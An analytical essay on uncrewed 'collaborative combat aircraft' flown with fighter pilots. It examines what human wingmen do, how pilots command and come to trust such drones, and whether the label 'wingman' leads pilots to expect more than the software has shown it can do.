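# Drone wingmen and pilot trust: what the word "wingman" claims about autonomous combat aircraft

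## Human wingmen, uncrewed combat aircraft and what trust means

"Collaborative combat aircraft", or CCA, is the US Air Force's term for an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter and acts on orders from the fighter's pilot. Air forces and manufacturers also use the name "loyal wingman", which is older than the current American programme and takes the word "wingman" from human flying. A wingman is a pilot who flies in support of another pilot, the flight lead. Fighter pilots normally fight in pairs, and each relies on the other to see attackers they miss themselves. Calling a machine a wingman compares it with a person whom the lead has good reason to trust, which may change how far pilots trust the machine. Judging whether it does, and whether that trust would fit the aircraft, requires knowing what human wingmen do, how pilots command a CCA and what psychologists mean by trust.

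### What a human wingman does

A wingman's job is humbler than the popular image, and the word has not always implied independent tactical judgment. In *How to be a Great Wingman*, Vicars (2015) drew on his time as an F-16 pilot to list four tasks in order of priority: keep the lead in sight, fly in the position the lead has chosen, shoot down what the lead says to shoot down, and put bombs on the target. He could decide only how to carry out these tasks. Wingmen, he wrote, answer an order with a hearty "Two!" whether or not they agree with it.

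Official manuals list more duties for wingmen than Vicars's four tasks. Most of the detail below comes from two U.S. Air Force documents: *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009), a manual for pilots on their way to fighter squadrons, and *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026), which F-16 crews must follow. Together they describe seven duties.

1. Keep position. The lead chooses the formation, and the wingman stays in it until the lead orders another or gives permission to move. In the basic two-aircraft formation the wingman flies 4,000 to 6,000 feet to the side of the lead. Avoiding a collision between the two is normally the wingman's job as well.

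2. Watch for threats. The wingman takes a share of the visual lookout and the sensor search, and keeps a backup check on navigation. When the pair fights a single enemy aircraft, one fighter attacks and the other supports, and the supporting pilot looks out for further enemies while tracking fuel and chances to leave.

3. Communicate. A radio call begins with a call sign, then gives the instruction, then the reason, so that the other aircraft is already turning when its pilot learns why. Brevity matters as much as clarity. Student pilots learn an old saying that a wingman "should never miss the opportunity to be quiet on the radio".

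4. Carry out the lead's intent. Wingmen do what the briefing laid down or what the lead orders in flight. A good one also anticipates, for example by moving in close before the pair enters cloud without waiting for the order.

5. Judge when a plan has failed. An F-16 wingman who cannot fulfil an assigned task must tell the lead at once. One who loses sight of the lead calls "blind" and gives an altitude to the nearest hundred feet, so that the two can separate vertically. In training, anyone who sees danger developing, or who has lost track of the situation, has grounds for a "knock-it-off" call, which under the rules of the U.S. Air Force (2022) ends all tactical manoeuvring.

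6. Speak up. Wingmen question the lead when an order is unclear, or when they see a safety limit or a rule about to be broken. In the U.S. Navy's *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate*, a training text, a wingman who has stopped an exercise then tells the lead why.

7. Accept risk for the lead. Written support for this duty is thin. The nearest rule in the student manual obliges the supporting pilot to keep clear of the attacking one "even when defensive", meaning while under attack, until the two have swapped roles by radio. The same manual offers a way out: a wingman may refuse the supporting role if taking it would mean being shot down. These rules ask for extra exposure to danger and stop well short of self-sacrifice.

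Much of this is procedure that software could follow. When the pilots swap roles, for example, one calls "engaged" and the other answers "press", and a wingman who has asked to attack keeps supporting until the lead gives that answer. Noticing that a plan has failed is much harder to script, because the wingman has to compare what is happening with what the lead wanted, including in situations that nobody briefed.

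Wingmen keep quiet on the radio unless they have something useful to say, and they must report at once when they cannot do their job. A lead who hears nothing can therefore take the silence as modest evidence that all is well, provided the wingman would notice their own failures.

### What a collaborative combat aircraft is

A CCA runs two layers of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and on course. Above it, mission autonomy turns a pilot's high-level order, such as to patrol a block of sky or search ahead of the formation, into manoeuvres and tactical actions. The order travels by datalink, a digital radio connection between aircraft. The fighter pilot does not fly the CCA by remote control, which would leave little attention for flying the fighter.

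In one flight test, an F-22 pilot commanded a single YFQ-44A, a prototype CCA built by the defence company Anduril. According to Airforce Technology, a trade publication, the pilot gave broad tactical commands and the software on board translated them into manoeuvres and simulated combat in real time. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or any details of the software. The flight is good evidence that a pilot can direct another aircraft with broad commands, but without those details we can conclude little about how well the software made judgments.

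The concept reserves the release of weapons for a human, so the pilot controls some of the aircraft's actions more closely than others. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a primer from the Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A human is "in the loop" when the machine takes no action without approval, which suits slow and separate decisions. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the person monitors its status and gives guidance, and "out of the loop" when it acts independently after some initial instruction, for instance because regular communication is impossible. By these definitions, a CCA pilot would be in the loop for a missile shot and on the loop for the flying that leads up to it. If an enemy jammed the datalink, the pilot would be out of the loop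 until the link came back.

Existing rules for remotely piloted aircraft suggest that a lost connection can play out differently with an uncrewed aircraft than with a human wingman. Under the 2022 training rules, when the datalink to a remotely piloted aircraft fails, crewed aircraft assume the link is lost and increase their distance from that aircraft. A human wingman who loses sight of the lead handles much of the problem himself or herself, by reporting it along with an altitude and moving away if no answer comes.

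The programme has moved from prototypes to purchases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that on 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril development and production contracts for the first increment, with aircraft based on the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service plans to buy over 150 of them by the end of the decade and to field about 1,000 CCAs in all. Airforce Technology gives an intermediate goal of 500 by 2032 and a procurement request of $996.5 million for fiscal 2027. The figure of 1,000 began as a planning assumption of two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service brief. A later brief from the same service cites a 2025 Air Force report that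 presents the aircraft as an enhancement to crewed fighters, not a replacement for them.

Under these contracts, the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the airframes, from a pool of six vendors, and expects to choose a primary supplier for the first increment by summer 2027. A government-owned software architecture lets it move any vendor's product from one aircraft type to another, and the full licence fee depends partly on feedback from operators. This makes good sense as procurement, but it matters for trust because a pilot could spend months learning where one vendor's software goes wrong and then find another vendor's software in an identical-looking aircraft.

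### Trust, reliance and calibration

The student manual lists three things in which a fighter pilot must develop confidence to overcome anxiety in combat: the aircraft, the wingman and the pilot's own ability. The U.S. Air Force wrote that list when the aircraft and the wingman were clearly separate things. Confidence in an aircraft rests on engineering, maintenance and hours flown in it, while confidence in a wingman rests on shared training and on debriefings in which people admit their mistakes. A CCA is an aircraft that is called a wingman, so a pilot has two quite different kinds of experience to judge it by.

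The concepts for describing that judgement come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Two papers laid much of the foundation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would help). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated trust as an attitude that guides reliance, and asked when a person's trust fits what the machine can do.

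Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions when the outcome is uncertain. A pilot who trusts a CCA is willing to let it act where a wrong action could make the mission fail or kill the pilot. Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires.

Reliance is what the pilot does, whether accepting the machine's action, checking it or overriding it. Hobbs and Li note that an operator may rely more on automation when the workload is overwhelming, which need not mean that the operator trusts it more. Reliance can also end abruptly. The F-16 has an automatic system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. Yet in a study they cite of pilots' trust in such a system, one pilot expected that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

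Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how reliable the machine is in a given task and setting. Overtrust leads people to rely on the machine for jobs it is unsuited to, while undertrust leads them to leave useful capabilities unused. Calibration also changes over time. According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and their trust then falls quickly once they see it make a mistake. A pilot could go from trusting an aircraft too much to trusting it too little without ever trusting it the right amount, even if its software never changed.

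Reliability "in a given task" has to be judged separately for each of the seven duties, because they are different tasks. A CCA might hold formation better than any human and be poor at recognising that the plan has collapsed. Lee and See used "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a machine instead of to the whole. A pilot with specific trust would leave formation-keeping to the aircraft and watch its tactical choices closely. Using one name for all seven duties may make it harder for pilots to trust each one separately, though that is a conjecture.

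Flight leads already do something like calibration with people. Under the F-16 manual, they may not give wingmen tasks beyond their abilities, so they have to know what each wingman can do. They learn this by flying with the wingman, listening to their radio calls and going over the mission with them afterwards.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and none of its numbers describes a real aircraft. A pilot has to decide whether to check a drone's chosen action before relying on it. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *M* the cost of missing the error and *c* the cost of a check, mostly in attention. Assume that a check always finds the error. The pilot should then check when

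*p* × *M* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*M*.

If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose the pilot believes that the drone errs 2% of the time. Skipping the check then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 of a check, so the pilot skips it. If the true error rate is 10%, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20, or two checks, and the pilot should have looked, though the reasoning was correct given the wrong estimate. The opposite mistake wastes less here. A pilot who believes the rate is 10% when it is 2% uses a whole check to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, wasting 0.6 of a check each time, while the overtrusting pilot wastes one whole check.

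Some mistaken beliefs do no harm. A pilot who puts the rate at 6% when it is really 10% trusts the drone too much, but still checks, because both figures are above the 5% threshold. A mistaken belief changes the decision only when it falls on the wrong side of that threshold, so a change in trust on a questionnaire may not change how much the pilot relies on the drone. If looking away becomes twice as dangerous in the middle of a fight, the threshold itself rises to 10%, and a pilot may stop checking without having changed their opinion of the drone.

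Adding drones makes the problem worse. If each of four drones has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The pilot who believes the rate is 2% expects about 8%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but four aircraft running the same mission autonomy would probably share its weaknesses. Their errors would then tend to occur together, so more sorties would have no errors and more would have several drones err at once.

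A name like "wingman" could change how often a pilot expects the drone to make mistakes, especially early on, when the pilot has seen little of it. A drone that errs 10% of the time will still complete ten actions without a mistake about 35% of the time, so a pilot who starts with much too low an estimate can keep it through a fair amount of flying.

The habit of trusting a quiet wingman might lead a pilot to that wrong guess. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that a human wingman also gets one action in ten wrong, but notices and reports four out of every five of those errors. Only 2% of the wingman's actions are then unreported errors, and a lead who takes silence to mean that nothing went wrong is right to skip the check. A drone with the same error rate that detects none of its own errors leaves the full 10% for the lead to find. A lead who carried the habit over to the drone would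 wrongly assume 2%.

The word could also have the opposite effect, if pilots held the drone to the standard of a trained colleague and rated it much lower after its first mistake. Or pilots might ignore the label and judge the drone by what they see it do in the air. Finding out whether and how the name changes the believed rate requires evidence from pilots, not just arithmetic.

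## Why air forces call the aircraft wingmen

The US Air Force was writing about "loyal wingman" drones 13 years before it adopted the name "collaborative combat aircraft". Officials have meant different things by the older phrase at different times, and some still use it. A pilot's expectations of a drone called a "wingman" depend partly on which of those meanings the squadron has heard.

### From "loyal wingman" to "collaborative combat aircraft"

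The term "wingman" appears in the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). The service's secretary and chief of staff approved the plan in June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan describes a drone that would "accompany and work with a manned aircraft". It would scout, attack ground targets and air defences, fight enemy aircraft and direct very small drones. It would also act as a "mule", carrying extra weapons for the crewed aircraft, and a large version might carry cargo or refuel other aircraft. The plan distinguishes this from swarming, in which one operator monitors a group of drones that divide the work among themselves.

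So the Air Force had a thin definition by 2009. It covers what the drone flies with and the jobs it does, but leaves out most of what makes a human wingman useful to a flight lead, such as spotting an attacker the lead has missed or reporting that the plan has failed. The planners did not explain "loyal" either. They expected the drone to defend itself and survive in dangerous airspace, whereas air forces now want many of these aircraft to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. They also used "wingman" and "mule" in the same paragraph, with little apparent distinction between a partner and a pack animal.

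The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan five years later, but the phrase "loyal wingman" remained in use, and Australia made it the name of a programme. Boeing built the aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force and marketed it as the Airpower Teaming System. In March 2022 the Australian government renamed the aircraft the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, after a native bat. The programme kept the older name for a while, and Defense News still referred to Australia's "Loyal Wingman program" after the change. According to *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), Australia wanted the aircraft in order to investigate how much automation to use and how people and machines might work together.

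The American name changed in the same year. In September, Defense One (2022) reported that the Air Force's plans for future air combat included a "Collaborative Combat Aircraft", previously called the "loyal wingman". That March, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had described a crewed fighter and cheaper uncrewed aircraft "operating as a team or formation", without mentioning wingmen.

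The Air Force does not seem to have published a reason for the change. One possible reason is that "loyal wingman" had become too narrow. Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, used the phrase for only one way of operating the aircraft, which she called tethered. A tethered CCA serves one crewed aircraft and is part of that formation's chain of command. An untethered one serves the whole mission and takes orders from an air battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft from a radar plane or similar post. The battle manager may turn down a fighter pilot's request for help because someone else needs the drone more. Penney expected the Air Force to want both kinds, which would require a broader term than "wingman". This explanation for the change is a guess, but the distinction matters to pilots because they cannot rely in the same way on a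 drone that may leave to help someone else.

Usage is just as mixed elsewhere. Britain's Royal Air Force described its Mosquito project as a loyal wingman, cancelled it in 2022, and two years later adopted a strategy for "autonomous collaborative platforms". In Germany the word has come mainly from industry. At the 2024 Berlin air show, Airbus showed a full-size model called Wingman, which it hoped to sell to the German air force. The joint fighter programme of France, Germany and Spain uses the more impersonal "remote carrier". A Chinese state-owned manufacturer showed its FH-97A as a loyal wingman in 2022, but a sales display is weak evidence of what Chinese pilots call the aircraft or expect of it. Manufacturers often favour the word and strategy papers often avoid it, though Boeing and Australia did the reverse.

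### Fighters and quarterbacks

On 3 March 2025 General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, announced that the American prototypes would also have formal designations, YFQ-42A for the General Atomics aircraft and YFQ-44A for the Anduril one. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* explains that Y stands for prototype and is dropped when production starts, F stands for fighter, Q for unmanned, and A for the first version. No uncrewed aircraft had carried the F before. Allvin conceded that this "may be just symbolic", and said it meant "human-machine teaming".

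The designation put the drones in the same class as the jets they would accompany, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's First Unmanned Fighters Are Here* reported that the Air Force had come to believe one crewed fighter could direct more drones than it first thought, using less sophisticated autonomy. The manufacturers mostly emphasized quantity. Anduril promised "semi-autonomous fighter aircraft" that it could mass-produce, and General Atomics promised "fighter capacity" at a lower cost.

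A later image was the quarterback, the player in American football who calls the play and directs the team's attack. In a December 2022 commentary for Navy Times, before the flights that made the image prominent, Ted Conklin, a technical director at the defence company Raytheon, imagined four or five CCAs running a set of "plays" while a human pilot "quarterbacks" from nearby. By 2026 the programme was planning further "quarterback" demonstrations, which Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* listed among the year's priorities. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight that October, the Air Force presented the pilot as an airborne "quarterback", according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, and ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

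"Quarterback" is a newer image than "wingman" and describes the pilot instead of the drone. It implies that the pilot will give orders to several others at once, which a flight lead with a single wingman does not do. It also suits software that runs rehearsed tactics, since a football team practises its plays beforehand. But it sets no particular standard for the drone. A quarterback's teammates do different jobs, so the pilot still has to find out which of them the drone can do.

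### Who still says wingman

The word "wingman" is still in use despite the official change. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft-buying command, said in a caption to a drawing of CCAs beside an F-35 that the unmanned systems "serve as wingmen". DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, published *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*. The military press freely uses the phrase "loyal wingman". Stars and Stripes (2026) applied it to drones in July, and Stassis used it in the opening sentence of her report on the "quarterback" flight.

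Air Force leaders have lately preferred "teaming". ExecutiveGov quoted General Ken Wilsbach, the current chief of staff, praising the October flight as a show of "crewed-uncrewed teaming". Announcing an earlier flight in which an F-22 pilot sent directions to a drone, Lockheed Martin (2025) wrote more plainly of single-seat aircraft that "command and control drones".

At a January event, before the prototypes had flown, Major General Joe Kunkel of the Air Force recalled what the older phrase had meant to him. He had wanted "this loyal wingman or this truck that had extra missiles", an aircraft that flew next to him and whose missiles he could fire. "That's, frankly, a lot of what CCA is right now," he said, according to MeriTalk. Kunkel's truck does the same job as the 2009 mule. He, at least, did not mean that the machine had a wingman's judgement. A pilot who understood the word as he did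 would have little reason to trust the drone too far, but one who knew it only from flight school might expect much more of the aircraft.

### The case for the word

Penney made the fullest case for treating the drones as members of a formation. She was writing about how the Air Force should design the aircraft and usually used the term "teammate", so she was not trying to defend the label "wingman". But her reasons for using human formations as the model are also the best reasons for the label.

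The first is that it makes clear to the pilot who does what. Penney used "control" over a CCA to mean the authority a flight lead has over the other aircraft in a flight of four. A pilot who hears that the drone is a wingman therefore knows that the pilot leads, the drone follows, and nobody in the cockpit will fly it by hand. According to Defense News, Penney told reporters that she opposed letting a second operator help direct a fighter's drones, because the drones might get contradictory instructions.

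The wingman framing also fits pilots' existing tactics and habits. Pilots flying in formation rely on what they call contracts, agreements made before take-off about who will do what in a given event. If the radios fail, a lead can rock the wings to call the others back into formation, or everyone can switch to an alternative plan and coordinate it by precise timing. Penney proposed that engineers write down these rules and exchanges and use them as a first model for the drone's behaviour. Flight leads already send wingmen commands by datalink, so they could use the same switches to command drones, and squadrons could include the drones in the debriefings they hold after every flight. Penney wanted CCAs to start from human formations but be free to go beyond them.

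Conklin drew the comparison more directly, expecting early CCAs to use a limited, predictable form of AI that could carry out planned tactics "just like today's human wingman". Its advantage was that engineers could test and certify it sooner, so pilots could trust it sooner. His comparison is also more modest, because it covers only a wingman who does what the briefing laid down, not one who notices that the briefing was wrong. He was writing as an executive of a company in the business, but the limitation he described was unlikely to help sales.

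Finally, the word can set a standard that pilots can hold the supplier to. An experienced human wingman may suggest a better course of action, or answer an order with "unable" and a brief reason. Penney counted this as part of real teamwork, so a drone that only acknowledged and carried out orders would fall short. Setting this standard seems to me the strongest argument for the word.

The word "wingman" works as a specification only if everyone remembers that the aircraft do not yet meet it, as Penney made clear. Software had beaten a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She called that an important step in building trust but pointed out that the contest involved no teamwork. A drone could therefore dogfight very well and still be a poor wingman. She described CCAs as both tools and teammates, and added that as teammates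 they cannot explain their reasoning as a person can.

### What the drone would have to do

Penney's report sets out five "imperatives". Two concern how the Air Force should develop the aircraft. It should design teams around the different strengths of people and machines, and involve pilots from the start. The other three are conditions the drones would have to meet in flight.

The autonomy must be dependable. Penney defined dependability as the probability that the drone will manoeuvre safely and carry out its tasks and contracts in keeping with its role, which is close to reliability "in a given task". She warned that pilots who trust the drones too little may micromanage them or refuse to take them into combat, while pilots who trust them too much may "blindly accept" odd behaviour that harms the mission.

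Her remedy was to give pilots better evidence during the flight. Separate software would monitor the drone's decision-making software and report on its condition. A minor fault could wait for the mechanics. A serious one would trigger a cockpit warning, as an engine fire does, and in the worst case the monitoring software would send the drone home. Pilots would also need to see where the drone's picture of the battle differed from their own and which sensor caused the difference, much as F-22 and F-35 pilots can already separate the combined picture on their displays into its sources.

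Such a monitor would give pilots the same reason a human wingman does to believe that silence means nothing is wrong. It is also the hardest part to build. Penney quoted researchers from an Air Force partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that machine-learning programs often "fail catastrophically" when conditions differ from those of their training. A monitor built on similar methods might miss the same unfamiliar situation that misled the software it was checking.

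The pilot must also have assured control, which for Penney meant confidence that the drone will respond properly to orders and intent, even in new situations or over a poor connection. She described a scale from directive to descriptive control. A lead uses directive control to order "abort" when an inexperienced wingman has flown too close to an enemy's missiles, and the wingman makes the tightest possible turn away. Clearing a wingman to investigate a possible threat alone is descriptive control. Leads direct new wingmen closely, which is exhausting because they have to imagine themselves in the other cockpit and more or less fly the mission for both pilots. They describe the goal and leave the rest to the wingman when they trust the wingman or are too busy to do anything else.

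When autonomous aircraft decide how to carry out a task, they can choose a method that a human lead might never have ordered. In one industry simulation that Penney reported, a swarm did what it had been asked to do by bunching together on the way to the target and accepting losses on the outside of the group so that the aircraft in the middle would get through.

Penney acknowledged that the two reasons for choosing a kind of control conflict. In a confusing situation the software is more likely to go wrong, so it needs close direction, but the pilot is also overloaded and least able to give it. Checking the drone's choices is likewise hardest in the middle of a fight. Human flight leads partly avoid this problem by learning before the fight which wingmen they can leave alone. Penney proposed letting pilots move along the scale of control during a mission, but a busy pilot would still have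 to decide which level to use.

Penney's last condition was a manageable workload for the pilot. The engineers developing the Sidewinder missile planned to fit a gauge showing whether the missile had found its target. The test pilot Glenn Tierney objected that pilots would have to look away from the enemy to read it, so the engineers replaced it with a sound, which pilots still listen for today. Penney wanted the same care taken with every exchange between pilot and drone. She argued for building the controls into the fighter's own displays rather than strapping a tablet into the cockpit. Industry was then leaning towards spoken commands, but she doubted they would be enough on their own. "Siri still doesn't understand me, right?" she told a group of reporters that included Defense News.

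These conditions are proposals from an experienced pilot, and her report contains no experiment to show that meeting them would produce well-placed trust. Her evidence that pilots distrusted the drones came from conversations. A weapons officer in a fighter squadron told her that, as something to go to war with, the systems were "not much farther along than PowerPoint", and an industry executive complained that operators "just don't trust the systems". The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for American airpower, and she argues for buying these aircraft in quantity. She therefore had little to gain by exaggerating pilots' doubts. Those doubts suggest that in 2022 the worry inside the programme was too little trust, in which case a friendly word seems more helpful than hazardous.

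Some of her complaints are now weaker, such as her claim that the Air Force was mostly leaving pilots out of development. Stassis reported that by 2026, airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had flown sorties with Anduril's aircraft to work out basic tactics, and that an operational test squadron had taken part in the October flight.

### Earning trust the way aviators do

Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy F/A-18 pilot who teaches fighter tactics, spoke to reporters at the 2025 symposium of the Tailhook Association, a society for naval aviation. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* summed up his view as a need to trust drones as much as human wingmen. Jbeily himself described how people come to trust each other. He called the wings on a naval aviator's chest "a sign of trust" because they show that the wearer has completed a known course of training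 and will behave in a standard, predictable way. If the reporter were his wingman, he said, he would expect consistent behaviour and could ask afterwards why the wingman had done one thing and not another. He wanted to apply the same idea to drones.

Jbeily thought simulation could do much of this work, partly because a pilot may never see the drone, which could be dozens or even hundreds of miles away. But he insisted on some real flying too. Navy pilots practice by firing real missiles at target drones because, he said, people in combat fall back to their basic level of training. He expected the same to be true of pilots who must trust a drone to use its weapons or carry out an order.

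His remark about distance fits poorly with the comparison. Keeping the lead in sight is the first thing a human wingman learns, and much of a lead's confidence comes from looking across and seeing the other jet where it should be. A pilot whose drone is a hundred miles away can follow what it is doing only through the datalink. Flying together would teach that pilot how the drone tends to behave, but much of the learning would have to come from displays and debriefings, which makes the question "why did you do that?" both more important and harder to answer.

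An earlier article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, had already turned a similar idea into a scheme. It started from two kinds of trust that aviators already have. They trust each other because they have all been through the same long training, and they trust their aircraft because of built-in tests, hours flown and preflight checks. Trust in a machine usually rests on trust in someone who has inspected it, and here that person is the plane captain, the sailor who readies the jet and signs off the checks.

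Under the scheme, the drone's software would go through increasingly difficult assessments, as a student pilot does. The article called for every pilot, "manned or unmanned", to be held to the standard of the Navy's Wings of Gold. Before each flight a robotics specialist would check the drone and answer for it to the crew. Other specialists would monitor its data, explain its decisions and approve new versions of its software. The drone would have to report its own faults, and aviators would need to understand which conditions make its judgement less reliable. The article called this quality "humility". Students would encounter autonomous aircraft early in their training. They might fly as wingmen to a drone in their first formation flights, because a beginner only needs a steady aircraft to follow.

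The article did not test the process it proposed, but the process has an advantage over simply calling the drone a partner. Each step gives the pilot a reason for trust that somebody can inspect, and a drone would be called a "wingman" only after passing every step.

The comparison with a pilot's wings is imperfect because wings certify a person, who changes little from one flight to the next, while software can change overnight. Under the Air Force's contracts, a different vendor's program may one day fly the same airframe. The writers recognized part of this problem. An F/A-18 pilot is not qualified to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft, and they wanted each AI qualified just as narrowly, for one combination of software, aircraft and mission. Applied strictly, the naval standard would require the drone to qualify again after every significant update, and the pilot to find out which version it was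 running that day.

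## The objection that the word claims too much

Under the scheme in *Proceedings*, the name "wingman" would come last. In practice it came first, years before any of these aircraft flew with a fighter. Sceptics can object to this without doubting that the aircraft are useful or that the software will improve. Their argument goes like this:

1. Calling an aircraft a wingman implies that it does what a human wingman does.
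2. Several of a human wingman's duties take judgement. Wingmen have to understand what the lead is trying to achieve, notice when the plan no longer achieves it, and speak up. A loyal one does so even at some risk.
3. In public tests the software has performed only some of these duties, mostly those that take the least judgement.
4. The word therefore invites pilots to expect things that nobody has shown the aircraft can do.
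5. Pilots who expect too much of the aircraft will check it too little.

The sceptic's argument is only that nobody has shown software reporting failed plans as dependably as a good lieutenant does. It does not depend on the stronger claim that a machine cannot judge. If software did this, a pilot would have little reason to care whether it had "really" judged anything.

### What speakers mean by the word

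Some people who use the word do mean the whole job of a human wingman. An essay on drone swarms in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, defined loyal wingmen as one or a few full-sized remote aircraft that take on "traditional manned wingman roles". MiGFlug's *One Pilot, One Fighter, One Drone Wingman*, a commercial blog post, went further and compared a drone that had flown under an F-22 pilot's direction to a subordinate officer "using its own judgment". The post is not an authority on what the software does, but it shows what the word can suggest to a reader. TWZ noted that Jbeily's demand that aviators trust drones as much as human wingmen echoed earlier comments from members of the Air Force and the Marine Corps.

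Others mean much less by the word. In his Harvard Belfer Center paper *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Brian Moscioni used it mainly to reassure readers that drones would add to human pilots instead of replacing them. That is a claim about pilots' jobs, and it would be true of a drone that only carried missiles. The trade journal European Security & Defence (2025) put "wingmen" in quotation marks when it introduced the aircraft.

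Defenders of the word can reply that pilots know it is shorthand. Fighter pilots already call their agreements "contracts" and answer "press" to mean "go ahead" without confusing anyone. This is a reasonable reply, but listeners can know that "wingman" is shorthand without knowing what it stands for, since General Kunkel had a truck in mind and Commander Jbeily was thinking of a colleague.

A second reply is that flight leads do not fully trust young human wingmen either. On this view, "wingman" names a position in the formation, and the lead still has to find out how good the pilot or aircraft filling it is.

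A lead can guess how a new human wingman will go wrong, having once been one, but software can go wrong where no person would. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a program that took an image of a turtle for a gun after someone altered its pixels in ways the human eye could not see. A lead who imagines himself in the other cockpit, as Penney said leads do with beginners, will not foresee a mistake like that. The drone has one advantage over the lieutenant, since engineers can run the same software through thousands of simulated missions before anyone flies with it. The comparison with a beginner is therefore a good reason to trust the drone slowly but a poor guide to which mistakes to look for.

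### The duties that take judgement

The public record is strongest on flying and shooting. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had locked on to a digital target over the Mojave Desert and fired an air-to-air missile at it, Stars and Stripes reported. The test is a real step towards the duty of shooting down what the lead says to shoot down, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft would have noticed if the target had been the wrong one.

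*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, distinguished taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is the activities and equipment skills a job requires, while teamwork covers how members understand each other's roles, share information and adapt together. The studies of military teams it drew on found that members of the most successful teams communicated clearly, helped each other, and could spot and start additional tasks when needed. Firing a missile is taskwork, but a good human wingman who moves in close before entering cloud, without waiting for the order, is doing teamwork.

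In a debriefing, a human wingman can say what he saw and why he turned. The Air Force's experimental CCA unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to bring a separate AI assistant, called ARCADE, into its mission debriefings. ARCADE may well be more thorough than a tired pilot. But if it works from flight records, its account is a reconstruction, which could be plausible without giving the real reason the drone's software acted as it did.

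Calling a drone wingman "loyal" also implies a motive. When a human wingman stays with a lead under attack, the lead values it because the wingman could have left. A drone stays because its software keeps it there, and one that leaves may be following an order from a battle manager. Lionel Robert, who studies information at the University of Michigan, has warned of three problems with human-like robots that people treat as peers or teammates. The accounting magazine Strategic Finance lists them as misuse arising from emotional attachment, false expectations of the robot's responsibility, and wrong beliefs about what it is suitable for. "Loyal" seems most likely to encourage the false expectations, because a program cannot be responsible for staying loyal as a person can. Attachment would be awkward too, because commanders are supposed to be willing to lose these aircraft.

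Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that intelligent systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates", and the National Academies wrote a year later that AI fell "substantially short" of the criteria for an effective teammate. Both judgments predate the prototypes now flying, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they cannot show that today's mission autonomy fails at teamwork. But the military was already talking about machine partners while its own advisers were saying that it did not have them yet.

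### One name for many functions

A more recent criticism concerns loose labels in general. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems that armed forces call AI and argues that debates should drop the term as far as possible, because each system fails in its own way. Facial recognition can match the wrong person. Software that summarises intercepted Russian speech is less exposed to that problem, but might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Criticism of "military AI" therefore says little about either system, and a rule written for both may not suit either. The paper adds that the word "intelligence" can influence what people think a system can do.

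The paper criticises the term "AI", not "wingman", which it uses itself, in quotation marks, when discussing CCAs. It says the aim is generally to make the aircraft sophisticated enough to act as subordinate "wingmen" to human pilots, who would direct groups of them. But its reasoning also applies to "wingman". The paper lists functions that AI might perform in such an aircraft: navigation, saving fuel, identifying and selecting targets, engaging them, timing the release of weapons, assessing the damage and analysing the mission afterwards. The word "wingman" covers all these functions, though each raises its own problems.

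The paper's list, which is only illustrative, shares navigation and attacking targets with the seven duties of a human wingman. It doesn't include telling the lead that the plan has failed or questioning an unclear order, so an engineer could meet every item on it and deliver an aircraft that never does either.

Wood and colleagues are more worried about what happens to the pilot. They expect commanding the drones to become more mentally demanding as the drones become more numerous and sophisticated. Combat run by software may also move faster than a person can follow, and the human may start to look like a "temporal bottleneck" that delays every decision. They fear that this would create pressure to reduce the human's part and would make the ethical and legal problems worse.

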